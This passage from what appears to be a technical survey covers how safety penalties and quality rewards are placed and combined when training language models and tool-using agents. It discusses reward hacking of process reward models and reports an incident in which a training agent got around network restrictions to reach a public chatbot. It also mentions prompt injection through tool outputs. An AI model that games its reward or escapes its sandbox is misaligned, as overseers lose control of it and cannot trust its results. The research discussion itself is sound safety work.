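Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of token matters. In one response that named a search engine from insufficient clues, DATC put extra suppression on "Google". When they shuffled DATC's weights among the positions within each response, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. When they instead ignored whether the update and the reward gradient pointed the same way and used only their sizes, the win rate fell to 1.5%, so systematically wrong weights did far more harm than randomly placed ones.

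A stronger argument for scoring whole sentences is that a reward model may misjudge unfinished ones. After "This medicine is not", the next words could be "safe for children" or "only cheap but effective", so the score may change mid-sentence and then change back. A developer using RED can avoid these fluctuations by computing the score only at the ends of sentences. At $\lambda = 1$, every token in a sentence then has the same reward-to-go, which is the response's final score minus the score at the start of that sentence.

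Using larger pieces also saves computing time. On summaries, SCAR achieved less reward per GPU hour than ABC when it used single tokens, but more than any baseline when it used phrases. Cao and colleagues plotted only one run of each, however. For these practical reasons, sentences or phrases are a sensible default, even if some tokens deserve their own credit.

### New judgements of individual steps

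If the reward model's score doesn't reflect an error in the third line of a calculation, no way of splitting that score can reveal it, so someone has to judge the line itself. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written math solutions and trained a process reward model on them. When choosing among many candidate solutions to each test problem, this model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. But the researchers used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy, which could learn to exploit the model's errors with each update.

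Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate to limit the damage. Their method gives the answer check priority and decides separately for each GRPO group:

- If some answers are correct and others wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO.
- If all are correct, it gives no reward signal, as in ordinary GRPO.
- If all are wrong, it uses the process reward model's step scores.

In the last case, step $j$ of solution $i$ receives the sum of its own score and all later ones, $c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$. VeriGate then normalises these sums over all steps in the group, as GRPO does with total rewards. The table below shows averages over the six mathematics tests on which the researchers evaluated Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

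| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO) | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores, no answer check | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only where all answers fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step sums, no answer check | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate. Adding it to even the crude product of step scores raises the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, within about a point of the full method. VeriGate beats Dr. GRPO, which needs no process reward model, by only 1.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, which is the average of the relative gains on the six tests. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model it rose by 1.6 points, from 42.0% to 43.6%, and the largest relative gain there came from solving one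 extra problem out of 30.

Summing later scores can favour earlier steps even when all steps are equally good, and the normalisation doesn't remove this effect. If every step of every three-step solution scores 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then makes the first step more likely and the last less likely. PURE's developers traced planning without solving to the same kind of summation. A separate baseline for each position would remove the effect in this example.

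Agrawal and colleagues prove that multiplying all the sums for a prompt by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, does not change VeriGate's update, and they expect this to block a common form of reward hacking. The protection does not cover a constant added to the reward for every step. If a style earns an extra 0.1 on each step of a three-step solution, it adds 0.3 to the first sum and 0.1 to the last, which changes the update. This bonus also favours solutions with more steps.

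In a test on hard prompts, VeriGate reduced reward hacking. A policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 under an independent one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 under the same two models. VeriGate's solutions may have contained better reasoning, but both policies still had almost no correct answers, at 1.7% and 1.6%.

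The process reward model may be part of the reason. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low. VeriGate uses these scores only when every attempt has failed. That happens mostly on hard problems, where the scores are least reliable. Before training, a developer can collect correct solutions to some of those problems from a stronger model, then use the process reward model to score both these solutions and the policy's failed attempts. If the correct solutions don't score higher, the scores won't provide a useful training signal on those prompts.

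## Training on safety and quality together

Once a developer has chosen the signals, each response has a safety penalty at every harmful sentence and a quality score at the last token. The simplest way to use both in one training run is to subtract the penalties from the quality score and train on the result. Other methods exist mostly because this subtraction can go wrong.

### Four responses to one prompt

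Suppose the support assistant writes four answers of five sentences each, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The first answer, the most helpful, discloses a phone number in its third sentence and receives a penalty of 1. If the developer combines quality and the penalty into one score at the end of each answer, the totals are −0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.45. Subtracting the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives advantages of −0.55, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.05, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

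Now the developer leaves the quality score at the end and moves the penalty to sentence three. The mean quality is 0.7, so the quality advantages are 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. The mean safety reward is −0.25. Up to and including the leak, the first response has a safety reward-to-go of −1, or 0.75 below the mean, so its total advantage is 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.55, as before. After the leak, no penalty remains, so the safety reward-to-go is 0, or 0.25 above the mean, and the total advantage becomes 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

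| Response | One score at the end: all sentences | Penalty at the leak: sentences 1–3 | Penalty at the leak: sentences 4–5 | Sentences 4–5, separate baseline for each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leak) | −0.55 | −0.55 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| 3 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

With the same baseline, the new placement changes the update for only the two sentences after the leak. They contain the solution to the customer's problem, and training now makes them more likely instead of less likely.

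The last column uses a more precise baseline. No response receives a penalty after sentence three, so the average remaining safety reward there is zero, and only the quality advantages are left. The extra 0.25 in the second-to-last column adds noise but no bias.

It would still take a good critic to avoid penalizing the first two sentences of the leaking answer. According to Chen and colleagues, when PPO lacks one, most tokens' advantages have the same sign as the final score while the critic's predictions are small compared with that score.

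### Weighted sums and the scale problem

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results, wherever in the response the signals arrive. It works with unmodified PPO and needs only one critic. It assumes that the developer knows how much quality should offset a safety violation, and that the same trade-off suits every prompt. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot training, rejects fixed weights because a run with a high task reward can still be favoured when it exceeds the safety budget.

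Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used GRPO with a weighted sum of four scores as the reward. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, weighted the four equally, and sampled four responses per prompt. On adversarial prompts, the safety score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and its other scores rose too. The evidence is weak, because the reward model used in training also did the final scoring and the only comparison was with the untrained model. Equal weights can also reward an unsafe answer more than a safe refusal. For example, an answer that scores 0 for safety and 1 for everything else averages 0.75, while a refusal that scores 1 for safety and politeness, 0.5 for meaningfulness and 0.2 for actionability averages 0.675.

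Weights are harder to choose when one signal arrives at every token and the other only once. Suppose a classifier gives harmless text a risk of 0.002 per token, and the developer subtracts this from the reward at every token. Over 1,000 tokens the penalty adds up to 2, which is more than the highest possible quality score of 1. A complete answer of 1,000 tokens with quality 0.9 then has a total reward of −1.1, while a 50-token refusal with quality 0.2 has a total of +0.1. The model learns to refuse, although neither response contains anything unsafe.

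The developer can prevent this by setting risks below a threshold to zero, or by penalising only changes in the score from one prefix to the next. Dividing the penalty by the length would bring back the padding problem. The developer should choose the weights by comparing totals over whole responses, since a per-token value of 0.002 looks negligible but can add up over a long response.

### Normalising each signal separately

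GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates another scale problem. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so passing the second test does not increase the advantage. The GDPO method normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. It then normalises again over the whole batch to keep the size of updates stable. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives a general proof that responses with equal weighted totals can get different advantages under GDPO.

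Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, examine the same choice when the weight on safety changes during training. If the developer adds the signals first, the effective weight of signal $k$ is

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the group. In the four-response group it is 0.158 for quality, 0.433 for cost and 0.335 for the total. Nominal weights of 1 and 1 therefore become 0.47 for quality and 1.29 for cost. In a group without violations, quality gets a weight of 1 and cost has no influence. Raising the weight on one constraint also changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

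Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise first and add afterwards. They report more stable learning in a grid world with two kinds of violation, each limited to 1%, and better adherence to constraints in simulated driving and mathematics. But normalising first changes the trade-off between the signals. In the four-response group it gives

| Response | Quality | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leak) | +1.26 | −1.73 | −0.47 |
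| 2 | −0.63 | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.63 | +0.58 | +1.21 |
| 4 | −1.26 | +0.58 | −0.69 |

The answer with the leak now ranks above a harmless answer of quality 0.5. With equal weights, the penalty for a leak no longer equals one point of quality, and the safety weight has to exceed about 1.1 for the harmless answer to rank higher again. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

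Normalising the cost within each group also hides how serious a violation is. If one response in a group of $G$ has a cost and the others have none, its safety advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however large that cost is. In a group of four, a response that makes a curt remark and one that publishes a customer database would both get −1.73. For safety costs, it seems better to divide each signal by a fixed scale measured over many prompts, which preserves differences in severity.

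Leaving out the division is also risky. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use runs, GRPO without the division learned to make correct calls but not to follow the required format. GDPO learned both and also did better than GRPO on mathematics and code. None of these tasks measured harm, so the results show that GDPO can balance several rewards but don't show whether it prevents rare violations.

### A critic for each signal

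With PPO, a developer can train one critic to predict the remaining quality reward and another to predict the remaining safety penalty, compute an advantage from each, and add the two. Splitting the critic makes little difference by itself, because generalised advantage estimation is linear. If both signals use the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the combined advantage equals that of a single critic that predicts the sum of the two values.

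The benefit comes from using a different $\lambda$ for each reward. The quality score arrives at the end of the sequence, so its $\lambda$ has to be close to 1 for the score to reach early tokens before the critic has learned much. A penalty that arrives with the harmful sentence can use a lower $\lambda$. In the earlier example, the assistant leaks one time in ten and the critic predicts only the average return at each position. With a safety $\lambda$ of 0.5, the five sentences of a leaking response get advantages of −0.225, −0.45, −0.9, 0 and 0. The third sentence, which contains the leak, gets the full −0.9, and the first gets a quarter of that.

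This assumes that the sentence in which harm appears also caused it. An opening that promises a forbidden recipe would receive little of the penalty until the critic learned to rate it as dangerous. A separate discount for safety would have the same drawback even with a perfect critic. The second critic also takes memory, although it may be possible to add it to the first as a small output layer.

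### Safe RLHF and the Lagrange multiplier

A developer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize violations can adjust the penalty during training with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that rises while the average violation score exceeds a chosen limit and falls while it stays below. Researchers at Peking University brought this method from safe reinforcement learning to language models in 2023 with *Safe RLHF*, and many later methods are variations on it.

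Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their agreement was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A reward model learned from the helpfulness ranking, and a *cost model* learned from the harmlessness ranking. The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, so that a cost above zero classes a response as harmful.

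Let $m$ be the multiplier, and $J_C$ a moving average of the cost minus the limit. The update is

$$\ln m_{k+1} = \ln m_k + \alpha\, m_k\, J_C .$$

With $m = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, the multiplier $m$ rises by about 2% to 1.02. The percentage change is roughly proportional to $m$, so at $m = 0.1$ the same excess raises it by only 0.2%. The multiplier is therefore slow to recover after falling during a safe period. The model trains on the quality objective with weight $1/(1+m)$ and on the cost objective with weight $m/(1+m)$, so at $m = 4$ the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

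Safe RLHF computes separate advantages for reward and cost but places both scores at the last token. Earlier tokens receive only the drift penalty, split equally between the two signals. The method therefore distinguishes safety from quality, but its scores don't show which part of the response was unsafe or poorly written. In the four-response example, the sentences after the leak would still be penalised along with it unless the cost critic had learned to recognise the leak.

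A developer who copies the method should also check the clipping. The printed formula applies PPO's minimum to the cost the same way it does to the reward, although training should lower the cost. As a result, a harmful token that has become too likely gets no correction, and nothing limits how far the update can reduce the probability of a harmful token that has already become less likely. Combining the two advantages before clipping avoids both problems.

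After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Each round added new preference data, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the multiplier. A more direct test compared one round of Safe RLHF with training that used a fixed weight on the harmfulness penalty, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

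The limit, −3 in the second and third rounds, still applies only to the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a successor, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average. Another successor, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same kind of constrained problem.

The weight on the safety penalty can also fail to settle. While it is high, the model becomes cautious and violations fall. The weight then drops, and the violations return. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$ to increase $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to decrease it. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the players circle the solution at $x = y = 0$,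 and each round multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 rounds they are about 64% farther away than at the start.

The standard guarantees cover the average over all training rounds, but a developer deploys the model from the last round. Li, Ju and Shroff propose *optimistic* updates, which use a prediction of the next gradient to dampen the cycle. They prove that the last policy then converges to the optimum if training can choose any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy comes within some distance of the optimum, and that distance depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

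### High-confidence safety constraints

A multiplier can leave the model slightly over the limit, and the average cost during training is a poor check because the model has been adapting to those same prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts kept out of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, has two steps:

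1. Train the model under a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit.
2. Generate responses to the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, return "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

For $n$ test responses with mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is $\bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. At 95% confidence, 1,000 responses give a bound of about +0.004, so the method rejects the model. With the same mean and standard deviation over 4,000 responses, the bound is −0.05 and the model passes.

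Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method returns a model over the limit with at most the probability the developer chose. In tests on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, they report that it produced safe models with high probability, and that the results were more helpful and harmless than those of earlier methods. The guarantee still applies to an average, and the version above assumes that this average is roughly normally distributed. A disaster that occurs in one response out of 10,000 would be missing from a test of 1,000 responses about 90% of the time, and the bound can't account for harm that doesn't appear in the test. A developer who retrains after a failure also needs new test prompts, because repeated attempts on the same ones will eventually pass by luck.

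A more basic difficulty is knowing what the cost limit means. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons determine only the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well. Unless the developer calibrates the scores against absolute judgements, an average cost below zero doesn't show that the responses are harmless.

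### A fixed penalty above the limit

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) make the opposite change to the cost model, dropping the comparisons and training a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone. They object that in Safe RLHF, five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels when the cost model is trained. A harmless response may then get a positive cost because it is slightly worse than another harmless one.

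This error is less inevitable than they suggest. Costs of −1, −2 and −3 rank three harmless responses while keeping them all below zero, which marks them as safe, so the two kinds of data need not conflict. But limited training and the loss term that keeps scores small can produce the error. Safe RLHF's cost models classified only about 85% of responses correctly in the second and third rounds.

Their second objection is that the cost model reacts to keywords. One user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the answer recommended calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that answer 0.80, on the unsafe side, while the new classifier scored it 0.05. A refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical got 0.70 from the cost model and 0.35 from the classifier. In training, a cost of 0.70 would punish the model for refusing. These are selected examples,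 though, and the classifier's agreement with human judgements of about 92% was measured on the developers' own test set.

The method also replaces the changing price with a fixed penalty $P$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - P \max\{J_C(\pi), 0\},$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost above the limit. Unlike a weighted sum, it applies no pressure while the average is within the limit. With a high enough $P$, it also bounds the violation. Let $v$ be the amount by which the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit. That policy must do at least as well as the best policy that meets the limit, $\pi^*$, so $J_R(\hat\pi) - Pv \ge J_R(\pi^*)$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $v \le R_{\max}/P$. To keep the violation below 0.01 with rewards up to 1, the developer needs a penalty of 100.

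Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. That range is twice as wide, so it seems the penalty must be twice as high. In practice they use a moderate value that doesn't depend on $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. They also say that the theorem limits the expected cost, not the cost of each response.

Switching the penalty on and off can make training erratic. With a limit of 0.01 and batches of 64 responses, one violation of cost 1 raises the average cost of a batch to 0.016, which turns on the full penalty. The next batch without violations turns it off. Human judges preferred the trained model to competing methods in about 60% of comparisons. But the penalty and the cost model both differ from Safe RLHF's, so we can't tell from this result which of them helped.

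### Paying for quality only when nothing went wrong

All the procedures so far let a good enough response make up for a violation. A developer can prevent that by giving the quality reward only if the response contains no violation. The four responses then receive rewards of 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and their advantages are −0.475, 0.125, 0.325 and 0.025. The first response can't receive more than 0 while it contains the phone number, however helpful it becomes.

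Liu and colleagues tested conditional rewards of this kind in mathematics, where they gave a reward for brevity only if another reward reached a threshold. This worked better than raising the weight on the more important objective, because a model often optimizes the easier reward whatever the weights. The result applies only partly to safety, because their condition was the harder objective, whereas a model can easily satisfy a safety condition by refusing. The quality reward therefore has to discourage refusals.

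The condition also assumes a reliable detector. If the detector wrongly flags 40% of good answers about medication, those answers lose 40% of their expected reward, and the model learns to avoid the topic. If every response in a group violates the rule, they all get a reward of 0, and the group provides no signal about quality. A leak also gets the same reward as a harmless but useless answer, so a developer who considers the leak worse should keep a separate penalty at the point where it occurs.

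### Ending the response at the first violation

Another option is to stop generating as soon as a violation appears, apply the penalty and give no quality score. The first response would end after sentence three with a total of −1, so the four advantages would be −1.225, 0.375, 0.575 and 0.275. Stopping early avoids penalizing later sentences for the violation and saves the compute needed to generate them. It also makes training match deployment if the finished product has a filter that cuts off unsafe answers.

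Ending a response when it leaks private information penalizes the model only if continuing would have earned a higher total reward. This isn't guaranteed, because many reward models give negative scores. Suppose the expected quality score for a difficult request is −3 and the penalty for a leak is 1. A response that leaks a number in its first sentence ends with a total of −1, so training would teach the model to leak to avoid the lower score. The leak penalty must therefore bring the total below the lowest that a completed response can earn, including the drift penalty.

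The method also never lets the model continue after a mistake in training, so the model won't learn to withdraw a false claim or stop a dangerous explanation halfway. Elkoussy and Perez's agents often did worse when repeated violations ended the run, which suggests that stopping suits irreversible harms better than faults that later text can repair. False alarms also do damage, because they cut off good answers before the model can receive any reward for them.

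### When one objective improves at another's expense

Even a well-chosen combination can raise the total while one of its parts gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this *cross-objective interference* and show when a single small update causes it. If $s$ is the combined score and $r_j$ the reward for one objective, then for a step of size $\eta$

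$$\text{change in the average of } r_j \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, s)\big].$$

An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. In the four-response group, the covariance between quality and the combined score is −0.025, because the most helpful answer contains the leak. If these four were typical of the model's responses, the update would reduce leaks and make answers less helpful.

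Moving the penalty to the leak does not change this average effect. The model has to find answers that are helpful and clean to improve both objectives, and the third response suggests that it can do so.

Lu and Jiang compared their own method of combining objectives with nine others, including fixed weights and a Lagrangian method. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Interference occurred in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of these runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used fixed weights on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With GRPO's clipping, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs, again mostly on the Qwen2.5 models.

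A control run supports the explanation. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached an accuracy of 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward and 0.359 when the reward was a fixed-weight sum of all three, so the other objectives caused most of the drop in accuracy. The pass rate of generated programs also fell, from 0.565 to 0.424, as their length shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In both cases the model could earn the easy reward by writing less. A safety reward encourages the same behaviour, since a short refusal rarely contains a violation.

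Their remedy, COVER, tracks the covariance for each objective and raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest covariance target they tried for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance can miss a decline, however, because the formula describes one small step and not a whole run. On MATH-500, it was almost never negative, although accuracy dropped well below its peak. Developers should therefore plot quality and violations separately throughout training and not rely on the total.

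### Whether placement alone makes a difference

None of these studies of joint training varies only the placement of the safety reward. The Safe RLHF experiments varied the weight on the cost. Girgis and colleagues varied the order in which rewards are normalised and added, and Lu and Jiang varied the algorithm that sets the weights. All three scored whole responses. Quan and colleagues argue that a shared score gives the few security-critical tokens in a program only a small part of the signal, but their experiments didn't isolate placement either.

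The closest comparison is the toxicity experiment in Fine-Grained RLHF, where the runs differed almost only in where the reward was placed. That experiment trained on toxicity alone, so it can't show what happens when a quality score conflicts with the safety penalty. A direct test would keep the quality score at the end of the sequence, use the same detector and weights in every run, and change only where the safety penalty is applied.

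## Rewards for agents that act over many turns

Once the support assistant can use the company's systems, its text can look up an account, issue a refund or email a customer. The assistant reads the result of each of these *tool calls* before it writes more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a run as an alternating sequence of the model's actions and the resulting observations. The observations join the prefix, but the model didn't choose their tokens, so the policy gradient has no term for them. Everything the model writes between two observations is one *turn*.

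### Finding the turn, then the tokens

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. An answer to an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the 2025 AIME. Agents typically take 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per turn.

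With a single score at the end, a wrong call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it. As with the leaked phone number, moving the penalty to turn 3 removes it only from later turns, here 61 of the 64, and turns 1 to 3 still receive it. If all turns contribute gradients of similar size, this removes about 95% of the noise.

To assign credit, the developer has to find the turn that mattered and then the tokens that mattered within it. The simplest way to handle the second step is to give every token in a turn the same advantage. This does little harm when the turn is a short call, but more when the model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then outputs one wrong account number.

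Discounts also need to apply per turn instead of per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, almost no credit passes back through a turn of 2,000 tokens until the critic has learned to predict the result. If the same value applies per turn, a prediction error at turn 64 still reaches turn 1 with a weight of $0.95^{63}$, or about 4%. A developer can do this by setting $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1 within a turn and applying lower values only at its end.

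### Whether a turn caused the result

The direct way to measure what an action contributed is to return to the moment before it, try another action, and compare the results. Zhang writes the contribution of action $a$, compared with an alternative $a'$, as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{run with } a) - R(\text{run with } a')\ \big|\ \text{same state beforehand}\big],$$

and shows that the average difference over such pairs is an unbiased estimate. Both runs must start from the same state and follow the same rules afterwards. The answer also depends on the choice of $a'$ and on how the run continues, so two methods that both claim to measure "credit" may be measuring different things.

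For plain text, a developer can come close to restoring the state by feeding the prefix back in. An agent's state also includes the mailbox, the database and the web pages it has changed, so the developer needs a saved copy of the environment, though some actions, such as a refund to a real bank account, can't be replayed.

Without a restored state, a log may not show even whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose the assistant refunds half the customers to their cards and half in store credit, according to a preference that the log doesn't record, and every customer is satisfied. A card refund might have satisfied everyone, while credit satisfies only those who received it, or the reverse might be true. If each satisfied customer counts as one point, card refunds are better by half a point on average in the first case and worse by half a point in the second, but the logs are identical.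 Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove that no estimator can distinguish such cases using only the text, actions and rewards.

The survey's audit records which of six such difficulties each method is designed to handle. Two researchers independently coded 42 of the papers and agreed on 88.5% of the 252 entries.

| Difficulty | Papers whose method addresses it |
|---|---|
| No reliable check on intermediate steps | 32 of 42 |
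| The same text can hide different states of the environment | 24 |
| Tokens, tool calls and messages are different kinds of action | 20 |
| The developer cannot replay the run exactly | 19 |
| The log omits information that affects the result | 10 |
| Several agents influence one another | 7 |

A paper counts if its method responds to the difficulty, whether or not the response works. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges are only predictions of an action's contribution until someone has compared them with actual reruns, a conclusion more useful to a developer than the counts. Zhang proposes that every claim about credit come with a card stating the unit, the alternative action, the source of the evidence and a test that could refute the claim.

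Safety penalties often require less of this evidence than quality scores do. You can usually tell from a call and its arguments whether it sent one customer's record to another customer. But judging whether a diagnostic query at turn 12 helped to solve the problem at turn 60 requires estimating what would have happened without the query.

### Judging a call before it runs

A safety violation through a tool can be harder to reverse than one in text. A system that holds back an unfinished answer can still delete a harmful passage, but it can't recall an email once a tool has sent it. *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore places the safety judgement before execution. A classifier receives the user's request, the history so far, the proposed call and, where available, the tool's description, and decides whether running the call would be unsafe. It needs the history because harm can build up across calls.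 For example, one call might read a private record and the next might email the latest result to an outside address.

The penalty is easier to place in a tool call than in ordinary text, where annotators could not agree on the first unsafe token of a harmful answer. The last token of the call is a good place for the penalty, because until then the call has had no effect and the model can still abandon it.

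*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the action a model proposes from the action the system executes, and recommends placing sandboxes, filters or human approval between the two for high-risk tools. If a filter blocks a call during training, the developer should still penalise the proposal, because otherwise training does not discourage the model from proposing such calls.

A model also learns nothing from a penalty until it has made the mistake, so training has to take place where the worst possible call does no damage, which is hard to arrange. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused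 training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed it only after cutting off their internet access.

### A safety reward for each step

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a reward computed at each step. They classified user requests and tool outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive. The agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user before acting on sensitive ones, such as a request to delete a folder. If a tool's output contains hidden instructions, the agent should warn the user and wait for confirmation. The training environment simulated the tools and answered each request for confirmation with a random yes or no.

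The reward is a product,

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times r_{\text{scenario}} .$$

The format score is 1 if the agent ends with the EOS token and closes its reasoning tags correctly, and 0 otherwise. The scenario score is 1 if the agent did what the class requires. For a sensitive request, the agent must have asked for confirmation and then obeyed the answer, so this score can't be assigned until the agent has acted on the reply.

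The table shows scores for two instruction-tuned models before and after training on both kinds of threat. Higher scores are better except on InjecAgent, which tests attacks through tool outputs. BFCL measures whether a model calls ordinary tools correctly.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, developers' own test | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
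| Risky requests, Agent SafetyBench | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Tool use, BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Tool use, BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |
| Tool use, developers' own test | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |

The near-perfect scores come from the developers' own tests. On public tests, safety improved less and the larger model lost much of its ordinary ability, although Sha and colleagues conclude that the training preserves utility. The 14B model also scored worse on Agent SafetyBench when it trained on threats from both users and tools (43.5) than when it trained on threats from users alone (88.8).

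The reward may explain part of the lost ability. For a benign request, it depends on whether the agent made a well-formed call without asking for confirmation. It doesn't depend on whether the agent chose the right tool or filled in the right arguments, which BFCL measures, so nothing in the reward keeps those skills from decaying. The product also gives 0 for every failure, so deleting a folder without permission gets the same score as forgetting a closing tag. Adding a score for completing the task and a larger penalty for harmful calls would easily fix both faults.

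*RUBAS* (2026) scores a run only once it is complete, with separate scores for the safety of the tool use, the arguments and the response, and for helpfulness. It reports consistent gains in safety across several benchmarks and models while the agents remained useful. These results suggest that separate scores can help even when they aren't assigned to individual steps. Sha and colleagues do reward individual steps, but we can't tell from the two papers which placement works better, because their scores, data and tests all differ.

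### Measuring safety by its outcome

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model drives a car or spends money, the harm comes from the consequences of its actions, which the wording of its output may not reveal. They add that refusing is not always safe, because a car heading towards an obstacle will crash if the model steering it declines to answer. They trained a separate model, ReGuard, to monitor another agent's actions and replace those that would lead to failure.

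The safety signal is a *margin*, the signed distance from failure in the world, and a negative margin means failure. For shopping within a budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. For driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

The state changes only when an action is complete, so the EOS token of each action receives the margin of the new state, and every earlier token receives the margin from before the action. Suppose the budget is \$50 and the cart holds \$20 of goods, so the margin is 30. If the agent adds a \$20 item in three tokens, they receive 30, 30 and 10. If it then adds a \$15 item, also in three tokens, they receive 10, 10 and −5, and the minimum over the run is −5. Repeating the old margin doesn't affect a minimum, though it would distort a sum. Giving earlier tokens the usual reward of zero would be a mistake, because a margin of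 zero means the agent has no room left before it fails, and the minimum could never be above zero.

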